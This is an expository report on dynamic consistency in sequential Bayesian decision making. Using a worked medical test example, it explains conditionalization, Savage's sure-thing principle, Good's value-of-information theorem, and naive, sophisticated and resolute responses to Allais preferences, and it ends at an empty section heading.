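# Dynamic consistency and plan coherence in sequential Bayesian decision making

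## Plans, decision trees and learning

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when a situation she planned for arises, she still prefers the course of action she judged best for it in advance. This matters whenever someone can foresee that she will learn something before she has to act. A patient waiting for a test result, for example, can decide beforehand what to do for each possible result, then reconsider once she has it. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have all asked whether the later decision should agree with the earlier one. Most of them start from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent has degrees of belief, revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

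### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, so a patient who has credence 0.3 that she has a certain disease must have credence 0.7 that she does not. Agents have credences in events, which philosophers prefer to call propositions, such as that the patient is ill or that a test will come out positive.

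This patient has to decide whether to accept treatment. The treatment is unpleasant and works fairly well. Her utilities, which measure how good she finds each outcome, are these:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 70 | 80 |
| No treatment | 0 | 100 |

Each row is an act. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina (2023) formally treats an act as a function that takes a complete way the world might be and returns the utility of what the act would lead to there.

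Only the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary in these numbers. The rest has a meaning in terms of gambles, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and, after him, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Putting treated illness at 70 means that the patient would be indifferent between that outcome for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome (healthy, no treatment) and a 0.3 chance of the worst (ill, no treatment).

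The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the patient's credence that it will occur. If she had to choose at once, treatment would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 80 = 77 and no treatment would have 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, so she would take the treatment. The two expected utilities are equal when her credence in illness is 2/9, or about 0.222, and she would take the treatment at any credence above that.

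### The test

Now let her take a free test first. The test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if she is ill and 0.2 if she is healthy.

Theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* sets out the usual conventions. A square marks a choice node, where the agent acts, and a circle marks a chance node, where some uncertainty is resolved and she learns the result. Branches end in terminal nodes, where she gets her final outcome. The patient's tree opens with a chance node for the test result. Its two branches, positive and negative, each lead to a choice node with the same two acts. Either act leads to another chance node, where she learns whether she was ill all along. The nodes follow the order in which she learns things, so the node for the disease comes after the node for the test, even though the disease was present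 or absent before her blood was drawn.

A plan picks one branch at every choice node. With two choice nodes and two acts at each, the patient has four plans. Zendejas Medina defines a conditional plan as a pair of a condition and an act, such as "if positive, treatment", and a full plan as a set of these pairs whose conditions cover every possibility without overlapping. A pair can also have a set of credences in place of the act, so one can plan what to believe as well as what to do.

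The patient's plan can depend only on what she will know when she chooses. The rule "treatment if ill, none if healthy" would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 100 = 91, higher than that of any of the four plans. She cannot follow it because she does not know at any choice node whether she is ill.

To compare the four plans in advance, she needs her credence in each combination of health and test result. For illness with a positive result it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the others follow in the same way. Each cell below gives the utility of the act the plan prescribes in that case, and the last column gives the plan's expected utility, which is the sum of its cells weighted by the credences at the top.

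| Plan | Ill, positive (0.27) | Healthy, positive (0.14) | Ill, negative (0.03) | Healthy, negative (0.56) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only if positive | 70 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 86.1 |
| Always treat | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 77 |
| Never treat | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Treat only if negative | 0 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 60.9 |

So the best plan is to accept treatment after a positive result and refuse it after a negative one. It beats the best plan without the test by 9.1, which is what the test is worth to her.

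The ranking of the plans depends on the sizes of the utilities, not only on their order. If the value of treated illness falls from 70 to 10, the patient still ranks the four outcomes as before, from healthy without treatment down to ill without treatment. But the expected utility of "treat only if positive" drops to 69.9, slightly below that of "never treat", which stays at 70.

The table also represents a plan only by the outcomes in its row, as though the patient could choose the whole row at once. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Reduction. It requires that preferences over plans match preferences over the one-off acts that yield the same outcomes in the same circumstances. Someone who minds how long her uncertainty lasts might reject it. Hammond and Zank (2013), in *Rationality and Dynamic Consistency under Risk and Uncertainty*, name Reduction alongside dynamic consistency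 and separability when they ask how far the axioms of expected utility follow from principles about behaviour in decision trees.

### After the result

When the result arrives, the patient has to revise her credences. The standard rule is conditionalization. If C is her prior, that is, her credences before learning, then on learning E her new credence in any proposition H should be

C(H | E) = C(H and E) / C(E).

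The agent discards the possibilities that E rules out and scales up her credences in the rest, so that E has credence 1 and the remaining possibilities keep their old proportions. E has to be everything she learns, meaning the strongest proposition that her new experience entitles her to take for granted. The rule doesn't specify how she comes to learn E. As Zendejas Medina puts it, what the agent has learned is an input from outside the model.

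Her prior credence in a positive result is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. After a positive result, then, her credence that she is ill rises to 0.27 / 0.41, about 0.659. After a negative one it falls to 0.03 / 0.59, about 0.051. With these posteriors she can work out the expected utility of each act afresh:

| | Credence in illness | Treatment | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 0.659 | 73.4 | 34.1 |
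| After a negative result | 0.051 | 79.5 | 94.9 |

She prefers treatment after a positive result and no treatment after a negative one, as the best plan prescribed. Weighting the value of the better act after each result by her prior credence in that result gives 0.41 × 73.4 + 0.59 × 94.9 = 86.1, the same value she calculated for the best plan in advance. In the advance calculation, switching from "no treatment" to "treatment" on the positive branch adds 16.1 to a plan's value, whatever the plan prescribes on the other branch (86.1 against 70, or 77 against 60.9). After a positive result, treatment is better by 39.3, and 0.41 × 39.3 is 16.1. Learning the result therefore multiplies the difference between the acts by 1/0.41 without changing which act is better. By a general theorem, the same relation holds for any agent who conditionalizes.

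The patient was ready to accept treatment before the test and refuses it after a negative result, but she is still following her plan, which was to refuse if the result was negative. She changed her mind about the treatment because of what she learned from the test, which is easy to mistake for inconsistency.

### Dynamic consistency and separability

On this tree, dynamic consistency requires that a patient who sees a positive result prefers the act that her best plan assigned to that result, and likewise for a negative one. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, states the general property as an agreement between preferences at different decision points. If the agent has some chance of reaching a later point from an earlier one, she must rank the same courses of action best at both. The condition is needed because an instruction for a result she is sure she will not get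 adds nothing to a plan's expected utility, so her advance ranking does not determine which instruction is best.

Definitions of dynamic consistency differ. For Bradley and Stefánsson, an agent is dynamically consistent if she in fact carries out her original plan at every choice node. Siniscalchi's definition concerns her preferences, so a patient who no longer prefers her plan but follows it anyway meets the first definition and fails the second. This report uses Siniscalchi's definition from here on. Hill (2020) points out in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the property concerns plans for contingencies, so it depends on which contingencies the agent has in view. If the laboratory loses the sample and the patient had not considered that possibility, she has no plan to follow or abandon.

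Separability is a different principle. An agent who satisfies it compares her remaining options only by what can still happen, and gives no weight to how she got where she is or to outcomes that are no longer possible. Economists often call this principle consequentialism, but it is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) define it precisely: at any choice node, the agent must choose as she would if the rest of the tree were a separate problem. The patient would violate separability if she accepted treatment after a positive test but refused it when a clinic offered her the same choice, at the same credence of 0.659, without a test. What she would have done after a negative result is irrelevant. The second of the two calculations above relied on separability, since it evaluated each choice node in isolation. Working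 through a whole tree this way, from the last choices to the first, is called backward induction or folding back.

An agent who satisfies separability can still abandon her plan if she updates incorrectly. Suppose the patient has made the plan above and gets a negative result, but ignores it and keeps her credence in illness at 0.3. She considers only what can still happen, as separability requires, and finds treatment worth 77 against 70. She therefore chooses treatment, the opposite of what she planned.

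People may not in fact choose separably. Someone who has just had a lucky escape, for example, may feel that she should not push her luck. Cubitt and colleagues tested this by giving each subject a single choice for real money, between £8 for certain and a 0.8 chance of £14. Some subjects faced the choice straight away. Others reached it only if they first survived a 0.75 risk of leaving the task with nothing. One group of these subjects picked one square out of eight on a screen, knowing that six were losers, and another group picked six squares out of eight, knowing that one was a loser. Separability implies that this history should make no difference to the choice, and the experimenters found no evidence that it did. Because each subject chose only once, the comparison is between groups, and departures in opposite directions could have cancelled out within a group. No result of this kind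 could settle whether people ought to choose separably.

### Evidence and changing tastes

People can also abandon plans for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as a change in their utilities. Suppose the patient comes to dread the treatment as the appointment approaches, which lowers the utility of both treated outcomes by 40 points. After a positive result, treatment now has an expected utility of about 33.4, against 34.1 for no treatment. She therefore refuses the treatment she had planned to accept, even though her credences are the ones she foresaw.

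Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) gives the classic account of how someone can abandon a plan without learning anything new. A consumer divides a fixed stock of consumption over time under complete certainty, and the weight she gives to a future pleasure depends on how far off it is. These weights shift as time passes, so she will generally drop a plan that was optimal when she made it. She will keep to the plan if she discounts all future dates at a constant rate, because the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always means to save for retirement but, each time the moment to save arrives, prefers one more small indulgence, even though she has learned nothing new about pensions.

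From here on, the agent's utilities for final outcomes stay fixed and there is no discounting. The only change between making the plan and acting on it is that she learns something.

One question is whether an agent still wants to act as she planned once she has the evidence. The patient does, and arithmetic was enough to show it because the question is about her preferences. Another question is whether she must act as she planned. If she learns E and finds that she would rather do something else, it is not obvious why her earlier judgement should bind her. Strotz thought it should not, because it is not rational to stick to a plan merely because it was once optimal if it is not optimal now. Zendejas Medina needs it to have some force. The best-known arguments for conditionalization show, at most, that an agent should plan in advance to conditionalize. Nothing follows about what she should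 believe afterwards without the further requirement of plan coherence, which is that rational agents carry out at least some of their best plans.

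## Why an agent who conditionalizes keeps her plans

The patient's two calculations agreed because the plans she compares differ only after a positive result. What they prescribe after a negative result adds the same amount to the value of each, so it cancels in the comparison. Leonard Savage made this cancellation an axiom in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the starting point for most later work on dynamic consistency.

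### The sure-thing principle

Savage's sure-thing principle concerns pairs of acts that have the same outcomes in some of the ways the world might be. An agent's preference between two such acts should not depend on what the shared outcomes are. Write fEh for the act that has the outcomes of f if E is true and the outcomes of h if E is false. The principle is then:

If an agent prefers fEh to gEh, she also prefers fEk to gEk, whatever h and k are.

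Let E be a positive test result. The patient prefers "treat only if positive" to "never treat", and both plans prescribe no treatment after a negative result. By the principle, she must also prefer "always treat" to "treat only if negative", because these two plans differ in the same way after a positive result and both prescribe treatment after a negative one.

Savage used the sure-thing principle to define preference given an event. An agent prefers f to g given E if she prefers fEh to gEh, the acts that match f and g respectively on E and both match h outside it. Without the principle, her preference between fEh and gEh could depend on h, and the definition would not pick out a single preference. She has this preference in advance, when she ranks whole acts and has not yet learned anything. The definition does not settle whether she will have the same preference after learning E.

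For an expected-utility maximizer who conditionalizes, she will. The expected utility of fEh is a sum over all the ways the world might be, and it splits in two:

EU(fEh) = Σ (s in E) C(s) u(f(s)) + Σ (s not in E) C(s) u(h(s)).

The second sum is the same for gEh, so subtracting leaves only the cases in E:

EU(fEh) − EU(gEh) = Σ (s in E) C(s) [u(f(s)) − u(g(s))].

For any s in E, the prior C(s) equals C(E) × C(s | E). Taking out the common factor gives

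EU(fEh) − EU(gEh) = C(E) × [EU(f | E) − EU(g | E)],

where EU(f | E) is the expected utility of f calculated with the credences C(· | E). As long as C(E) is positive, the two sides have the same sign. So the agent prefers f to g given E, in Savage's sense, exactly when f has the higher expected utility by C(· | E). If she conditionalizes, those are the credences she will have once she learns E, and her later preference matches the one she had in advance.

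The same algebra covers a whole plan. Suppose she will learn exactly one of E₁, …, Eₙ, and her plan assigns act aₖ to Eₖ. The plan's expected utility is

Σₖ C(Eₖ) × EU(aₖ | Eₖ).

Each act appears in only one term, so she can maximize the total by choosing the best act for each Eₖ separately, as she does when she folds back the tree. The same procedure works in a longer tree because conditionalizing on E and then on F gives the same credences as conditionalizing on both at once. Her utilities also have to stay fixed. Siniscalchi (2011) derives dynamic consistency from Bayesian updating together with unchanged risk preferences.

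The sum also assumes that each result has the same probability whichever plan she adopts. Savage's framework guarantees this because it treats acts and events as different kinds of thing. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, both are propositions, which agents rank by desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, asked which proposition a plan would be in such a theory. A natural answer is a conjunction of conditionals, such as "if positive, I accept treatment, and if negative, I refuse."

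Whether the agent keeps her plan can then depend on what "if" means. Under the material conditional of elementary logic, "if positive, treatment" is true whenever the result is negative. The plan is then equivalent to a disjunction of the situations it could end in, and the truth of that disjunction can be evidence about which situation is actual. Suppose plan 1 leads to an outcome worth 0 after a positive result and 90 after a negative one, while plan 2 leads to 10 and 100. Plan 2 is better either way. But if plan 1's disjunction makes a negative result 90% likely and plan 2's makes a positive result 90% likely, the desirabilities are 81 for plan 1 and 19 for plan 2. The agent prefers plan 1 in advance but switches to plan 2 whatever the result. Huttegger and Rothfus restore dynamic consistency by reading the conditional as indicative, so that the agent supposes the result is in fact positive.

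### Why other update rules fail

Conditionalizing is sufficient for dynamic consistency. It is also necessary if the agent maximizes expected utility with the same utilities before and after learning.

An agent whose updating rule disagrees with conditionalization may not keep her plans. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies agents who respond to E by moving to the closest credences that rule out everything incompatible with E. Different measures of closeness give different rules, some of which agree with conditionalization. If closeness is straight-line distance, the agent divides the probability of the excluded cases equally among the remaining ones, whereas conditionalization divides it in proportion to their old probabilities.

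A patient who follows the equal-sharing rule redistributes 0.59 of her credence after a positive result. Her credence that she is ill becomes 0.27 + 0.295 = 0.565. This is well below the 0.659 she would reach by conditionalizing but above the 2/9 at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so she accepts treatment, as planned. After a negative result she redistributes 0.41, and her credence that she is ill becomes 0.03 + 0.205 = 0.235. This is just above 2/9, so she accepts the treatment she had planned to refuse.

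After a positive result, her error doesn't change the medical decision, but it can change how she bets. Suppose that after a positive result she can choose between a ticket worth 1 unit of utility if she is ill and 0.6 units for certain, and that she gets nothing after a negative result. Before she knows the result, the ticket adds 0.27 to the value of a plan and the certain option adds 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.246, so she plans to take the ticket. Once the result is positive, she values the ticket at 0.565, so she takes the 0.6 units instead.

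This kind of bet is enough to prove the general result. Let p be her prior credence in H given E, and let q be the credence in H that she adopts on learning E. If p and q differ, choose a number r between them. Suppose that, if E occurs, she can choose either a ticket worth 1 if H is true or a certain payment of r. In advance, the ticket contributes C(E) × p to a plan's expected value, and the payment contributes C(E) × r. After learning E, she compares q with r. Because r lies between p and q, she now prefers the option she had planned to reject, and she abandons her plan. Such an r exists unless she conditionalizes, which makes q equal to p.

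Economists relied on this converse long before anyone wrote out a proof. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gave axioms that together yield expected utility and Bayesian updating, and proved how both relate to dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, still found no theorem stating exactly this converse, so they supplied one. Their condition of dynamic consistency is deliberately weak. They compare the chosen plan only with available plans that agree with it outside E. Someone who spreads a fixed budget over bets on several events will wish, once E has happened, that she had staked everything on E. This wish doesn't make her dynamically inconsistent, because staking everything on E would have changed what she got if E were false.

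Because this condition is so weak, the argument also requires that the agent's updated preferences not depend on which options she had. In the medical decision, the patient would carry out her plan with any credence above 2/9 after a positive result and any credence below 2/9 after a negative one, so consistency on a single set of options allows many different posteriors. An agent who adopted a different posterior for each set of options could be consistent every time without conditionalizing. If she must use the same posterior for all of them, only the conditional probability guarantees that she is consistent.

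### Starting from less than expected utility

Both directions of the theorem assume that the agent has credences and maximizes expected utility with them. Epstein and Le Breton's *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (1993) makes neither assumption. As Hanany and Klibanoff describe the result, the agent satisfies Savage's axioms before and after learning, except that she need not satisfy the sure-thing principle. Epstein and Le Breton replaced that principle with an update rule due to the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler. Under this rule, if the agent originally chose plan g and then learns E, she ranks f above h if and only if she ranked fEg above hEg in advance. The rule makes her dynamically consistent by construction.

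They showed that such an agent must be "probabilistically sophisticated", meaning that a single probability function represents her beliefs and that she cares about an act only through the probabilities it gives to the various outcomes. The argument thus derives her credences. An example shows part of the reason. Suppose the agent has learned that exactly one of A and B is true, and she would rather win a prize if A is true than if B is. One of Savage's remaining axioms requires that the event she treats as more likely stay the same when the stakes change, so she must also rather suffer a loss if B is true than if A is. The update rule requires the same agreement between gains and losses in her preferences before she learns that exactly one of A and B is true. An agent without a single probability function can violate this requirement.

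Epstein and Le Breton's agent need not maximize expected utility. She may give extra weight to certainty, as in the preferences Maurice Allais described. But she gives up separability, because her ranking after E can depend on g, which determines what she would have received if E had been false.

To be both dynamically consistent and separable, she must satisfy the sure-thing principle. Suppose she violates it: in advance she prefers fEh to gEh but prefers gEk to fEk. Dynamic consistency requires that once E occurs she prefer f to g if her plan contained h, and g to f if it contained k. But h and k concern only what would have happened if E were false, and if she is separable her preference can't depend on that, so she can't satisfy both requirements. According to Huttegger and Rothfus, Howard Raiffa was among the first to notice the connection between dynamic consistency and the sure-thing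 principle. Peter Hammond later based a justification of expected utility on this kind of reasoning.

The argument requires full dynamic consistency, including the condition that strict preferences remain strict. The chapter *Beliefs and Dynamic Consistency* proposes a weaker version that does not imply the full sure-thing principle, so some agents who do not maximize expected utility can satisfy it. Expected utility maximizers do not need the weaker version because, as the economist Galanis notes, they satisfy both dynamic consistency and separability, the two properties on which backward induction depends.

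### Events of probability zero

The derivation divided by C(E), so it doesn't apply when C(E) is zero. Economists call such an event null. Suppose the patient was certain that the laboratory would report either a positive or a negative result, but it then writes to say that it mixed up her blood with someone else's. To conditionalize on this, she would have to divide zero by zero. Dynamic consistency doesn't determine her response either, because her advance ranking of plans doesn't depend on what they prescribe for a null event.

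Dominiak and colleagues describe one way to fill the gap. The agent has a reserve set of credences in addition to her ordinary prior. She conditionalizes the prior on any event to which it gives positive probability, and she conditionalizes the reserve set when an event is null. Two patients with the same prior and different reserves would make the same plans but react to the letter differently, and neither would be inconsistent. Dominiak and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, which extends consistency to events that become possible only after a surprise. If the patient reads the letter and then plans what she will do when a second letter comes, she has to keep that plan too. This requirement leads to the conditional probability systems that Roger Myerson developed for game theory, in which an agent has definite credences given every event, including null ones.

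An event with any positive probability is non-null, however unlikely it is. If the patient had given the mix-up a probability of one in a million, the theorem would still apply and would fix her credences after the letter. Some theorists think that this is too rigid. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) traces the rigidity to dynamic consistency, which requires an agent's credences after an event to match her earlier conditional credences, even though an event she thought improbable may give her reason to rethink them. In Pietro Ortoleva's "hypothesis testing" model, an agent conditionalizes on expected news but reconsiders her whole prior when the news is sufficiently surprising. If her threshold for surprise is above zero, this flexibility means that she sometimes abandons a plan.

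### Consistent but mistaken

An agent can keep all her plans and still misread her evidence. For example, a doctor is considering an operation that is worthwhile only if the patient is at least 80% likely to be ill. The earlier test is positive for 90% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, but the doctor believes that only 5% of healthy people test positive. The doctor's prior for "healthy and positive" is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, when it should be 0.14. After a positive result, the doctor's credence in illness is 0.27 / 0.305, or about 0.885. The doctor planned to operate in this case and now does so. Only about 66% of such patients are in fact ill, so the operation is a mistake. It isn't a dynamic inconsistency, because the wrong figure was in the prior from the start and affected the plan and the later choice equally.

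Noor and Yang (2026) state this limit exactly in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They use "experiment" to mean a specification of how probable each signal is in each state of the world. An agent who maximizes expected utility before and after learning is dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule on some subjective experiment, which need not match the real one. An observer could recover this experiment from her prior by dividing her joint credence in the state and the signal by her credence in the state. For the doctor, this gives 0.035 / 0.7, the mistaken 5%.

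Noor and Yang look at how an agent responds when someone tells her the accuracy of her source. They can tell that she trusts the stated figures completely if only the ratios between the likelihoods affect her posterior. Her posterior then stays the same if a signal becomes ten times rarer in every state. They observe that people do not generally react this way. For example, a message from a relative asking for money makes one worry about the relative, but the same message from an acquaintance, which is much less probable to begin with, makes one suspect a scam.

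They show that an agent who drops this property, and keeps the other Bayesian ones, acts as though she mixes the stated experiment with an alternative theory of where the signal comes from. Suppose the patient gives weight 0.8 to the laboratory's figures and 0.2 to the theory that it reports "positive" whether or not she is ill. For her, a positive result has probability 0.92 if she is ill and 0.36 if she is healthy, so it raises her credence in illness from 0.30 to about 0.52. Someone who took the laboratory's figures for granted would expect 0.66 and might accuse her of underreacting. Now suppose the laboratory claims that positive results are ten times rarer, at 9% of the ill and 2% of the healthy. The ratio between the two rates is the same, but a positive result now raises her credence only to about 0.35, because the alternative theory has become the likelier explanation. She conditionalizes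 in both cases, and her credence rises less than the laboratory's figures imply because she doubts the stated experiment.

Statisticians who do not trust any model of how their data came about sometimes replace the likelihood with a loss that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data. They multiply the prior weight of each value by exp(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate they choose. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, show that the result is an ordinary Bayesian posterior only if the loss is the negative logarithm of a genuine likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Otherwise, they interpret the result as a rule for choosing at random among actions, not as a set of beliefs. All these rules give the same answer whether the statistician processes the data in batches or all at once, but this kind of coherence over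 time is not enough to make an update Bayesian.

### The value of free evidence

An agent who will carry out her best plan can expect to do at least as well with free evidence as without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, calls this the Value of Information Theorem. Philosophers usually credit it to I. J. Good, who proved it in his 1967 note "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, acknowledges that Savage had proved it too. Ramsey (1990) had proved it before Good or Savage, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death.

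If the agent decides now, she has to choose one act for all cases. The value of deciding now is the expected utility of the best such act:

max over a of Σₖ C(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ).

If she first learns which Eₖ is true, she can choose the best act for each case. The value of waiting is

Σₖ C(Eₖ) × [max over a of EU(a | Eₖ)].

In each case, the best act for that case is at least as good as the act that is best now. Every term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the corresponding term of the first, so the second total is at least as large as the first. The totals are equal only if some single act is best in every case that has positive probability. Learning first adds to the agent's available plans and removes none, since she can still plan to do the same thing whatever she learns.

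For the patient, waiting for the test is worth 86.1 − 77 = 9.1 more than deciding now. After a positive result she takes the treatment she would have taken anyway, so the whole difference comes from negative results. With probability 0.56 she is healthy and tests negative, and she gains 20 by avoiding an unnecessary treatment. With probability 0.03 she is ill and tests negative, and she loses 70 by skipping a treatment she needs. The expected gain is 0.56 × 20 − 0.03 × 70 = 9.1. A perfect test would be worth 91 − 77 = 14. The theorem applies to the expected gain, calculated from her prior, so she can still lose from a misleading result.

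The test is useful only because it can change what she does. It would have no value to her if her prior credence in illness were above about 0.70, because she would accept treatment even after a negative result, or below about 0.06, because she would refuse treatment even after a positive one.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false", because the proof relies on presuppositions that real decisions can violate. One is that getting the evidence involves no expense, delay or distress. If the test were so unpleasant that it lowered the patient's utility by 10 units, it would not be worth taking, because the expected benefit of its result is only 9.1. Another is that the same acts remain available afterwards with the same outcomes. If waiting for the result made the treatment less effective, lowering the value of treated illness from 70 to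 below about 36, she would do better to accept treatment at once. Taking the test must also not change whether she is ill, or anything else on which the success of her acts depends. Finally, the possible pieces of evidence must exclude one another and cover every case, and when she learns one, she must be able to tell that it is the one she learned. The theorem can fail if her evidence is opaque, meaning that it doesn't settle what her evidence is.

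Graves extends Good's argument to agents who are uncertain of their evidence and update by Jeffrey's rule. A patient who glimpses her laboratory report from across the room might become 80% confident that it reads "positive". By Jeffrey's rule, she then averages the credences she would have had after each result, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A free glimpse like this can't lower her expected utility either.

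Good also assumed that the agent will conditionalize and will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. The patient with the equal-sharing rule accepts treatment after either result, so the test that is worth 9.1 to a conditionalizer is worth nothing to her. A patient who took a negative result as a sign of illness, and a positive one as a sign of health, would follow the plan "treat only if negative", worth 60.9. If she foresaw this before the test, she would expect to lose 16.1 by taking it, even though it is free, and would have good reason to refuse.

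## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An expected-utility maximizer keeps her plans because the value of what she plans to do after one result doesn't depend on what she plans to do after another. Many people's preferences lack this independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known example in 1953, and theorists have since used it to ask what such people should do when they can foresee that they will abandon a plan.

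### The Allais preferences

Someone faces two separate problems. In the first she chooses between 1A and 1B, and in the second between 2A and 2B. The prizes are in dollars, and the columns give the probabilities.

| | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1B | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| 2B | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

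Option 1A is a million for certain, 2A is an 11% chance of a million, and 2B is a 10% chance of 5 million. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* reports that people in experiments most often choose 1A and 2B. The usual explanation is that a 1% risk of getting nothing matters a lot when the alternative is a certain million, but hardly matters to someone who will probably get nothing anyway.

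No assignment of utilities can make both choices maximize expected utility. If 1A is better than 1B, then

u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.01 u(nothing).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1 million) from both sides and adding 0.89 u(nothing) gives

0.11 u(1 million) + 0.89 u(nothing) > 0.10 u(5 million) + 0.90 u(nothing),

which means that 2A is better than 2B.

The choices violate the independence axiom, the counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle for known probabilities. It concerns lotteries that have other lotteries as prizes:

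For every lottery Q and every probability p above zero, an agent prefers A to B if and only if she prefers getting A with probability p and Q otherwise to getting B with probability p and Q otherwise.

Let A be a million for certain and let B be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each of the four options above gives either A or B with probability 0.11. With the remaining probability of 0.89, the options give a million in the first problem and nothing in the second. By independence, the agent should choose 1A and 2A if she prefers A to B, and 1B and 2B if she prefers B to A.

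Several theories permit the Allais choices. One is the risk-weighted expected utility theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). An agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the value of a lottery is

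u(x₁) + Σ (i from 2 to n) r(probability of xᵢ or better) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for probabilities between 0 and 1, the agent gives less weight to improvements that she might not get. For example, suppose r(p) = (p + p²)/2 and her utilities are 0 for getting nothing, 100 for a million and 113 for 5 million. The values are then 100 for 1A, 99.22 for 1B, 6.105 for 2A and 6.215 for 2B, so she makes both Allais choices, 1A and 2B. If she had to choose between A and B outright, she would value A at 100 and B at 98.06, and would take the million.

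### The second problem in two stages

The American decision theorist Howard Raiffa turned the problem into a sequence of events, which Lotito retells. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and the agent draws one at nine o'clock. If it is orange, she gets nothing. If it is white, she chooses between 1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 5 million.

At 8.55 she considers what to do if she draws a white ball. Planning to take the million amounts to choosing 2A and planning to gamble amounts to choosing 2B, so she plans to gamble. At nine she draws a white ball. At 9.05 she must choose between A and B, and if she compares them as she would if they were offered outright, she prefers the million. She has updated her credences correctly, her utilities for the prizes have not changed, and she has learned only that the ball is white, which her plan allowed for.

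An agent can make both Allais choices and still prefer B to A, the sure million. This happens, for example, if r(p) = p² and 5 million is worth twice as much to her as 1 million. She would carry out her plan in Raiffa's problem. But if an orange ball pays a million, she plans before the draw to take the million after a white ball too, because that guarantees her a million. Once she has drawn a white ball, she prefers to gamble. As Lotito points out, an agent with Allais preferences who considers only what can still happen will change her mind in one of these two trees, whichever of A and B she prefers.

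### Three ways through the tree

Strotz had already distinguished two ways consumers can respond to foreseeable changes in their tastes over time. Theorists now apply the same distinction to Raiffa's urn, and most add a third response.

A naive agent ignores the coming change in her preferences. At 8.55 she plans to gamble, but at 9.05 she takes the million. She therefore ends up with an 11% chance of a million, which she ranked below the 10% chance of 5 million when she made her plan.

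A trader could exploit her. Suppose she starts with a ticket that pays a million if the ball is white. At 8.55 the trader offers, for a small fee, to replace the million with the gamble. She accepts because she prefers 2B to 2A. If the ball is white, the trader offers to change the gamble back into a million for another small fee, and she accepts again. She has then paid two fees for the prize her first ticket offered. If the ball is orange, she has paid one fee and won nothing. Either way, she would have been better off keeping the first ticket.

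A sophisticated agent predicts that she will take the million after a white ball. Working backwards from that choice, she values the whole tree at only 6.105 by the formula above, the same as 2A. She refuses the trader's first offer because she knows she would accept the second. If she could bind herself at 8.55 to gamble after a white ball, the tree would be worth 6.215, so she would pay to be able to do so. On these figures, she would accept any chance of 5 million above about 9.84% in place of the 10% chance she cannot trust herself to take.

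The sophisticated chooser avoids the trader's fees but can still end up with an option that is plainly worse than another available to her. Suppose that at 8.55 she can either enter Raiffa's tree or take a separate lottery with a 9.9% chance of 5 million and no further choices. She takes the separate lottery because she values it at 6.147 and entering the tree at 6.105. Yet the tree contains a plan that gives a 10% chance of the same prize. She knows this plan is better, but rejects it because it requires a choice at 9.05 that she knows she will not make. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, uses dominance in sequential choice to argue for independence.

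A resolute agent plans to gamble and then does so. She would enter the tree because she expects to get the 10% chance of 5 million. All three agents rank this prospect highest before the draw, but only the resolute agent achieves it without a device to bind her.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, distinguishes two reasons for precommitment. An alcoholic who has decided to stop drinking may throw away the bottles because she doubts her willpower, and this helps her carry out a sophisticated plan. Another drinker may arrange for a friend to stop her after two glasses, so that she can have the evening she really wants. A resolute person would stop after two glasses unaided. The sophisticated agent who pays to gamble is like the second drinker. However, a precommitment device changes the decision tree, so its usefulness doesn't show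 what the agent should do in a tree without it.

### Paying not to know

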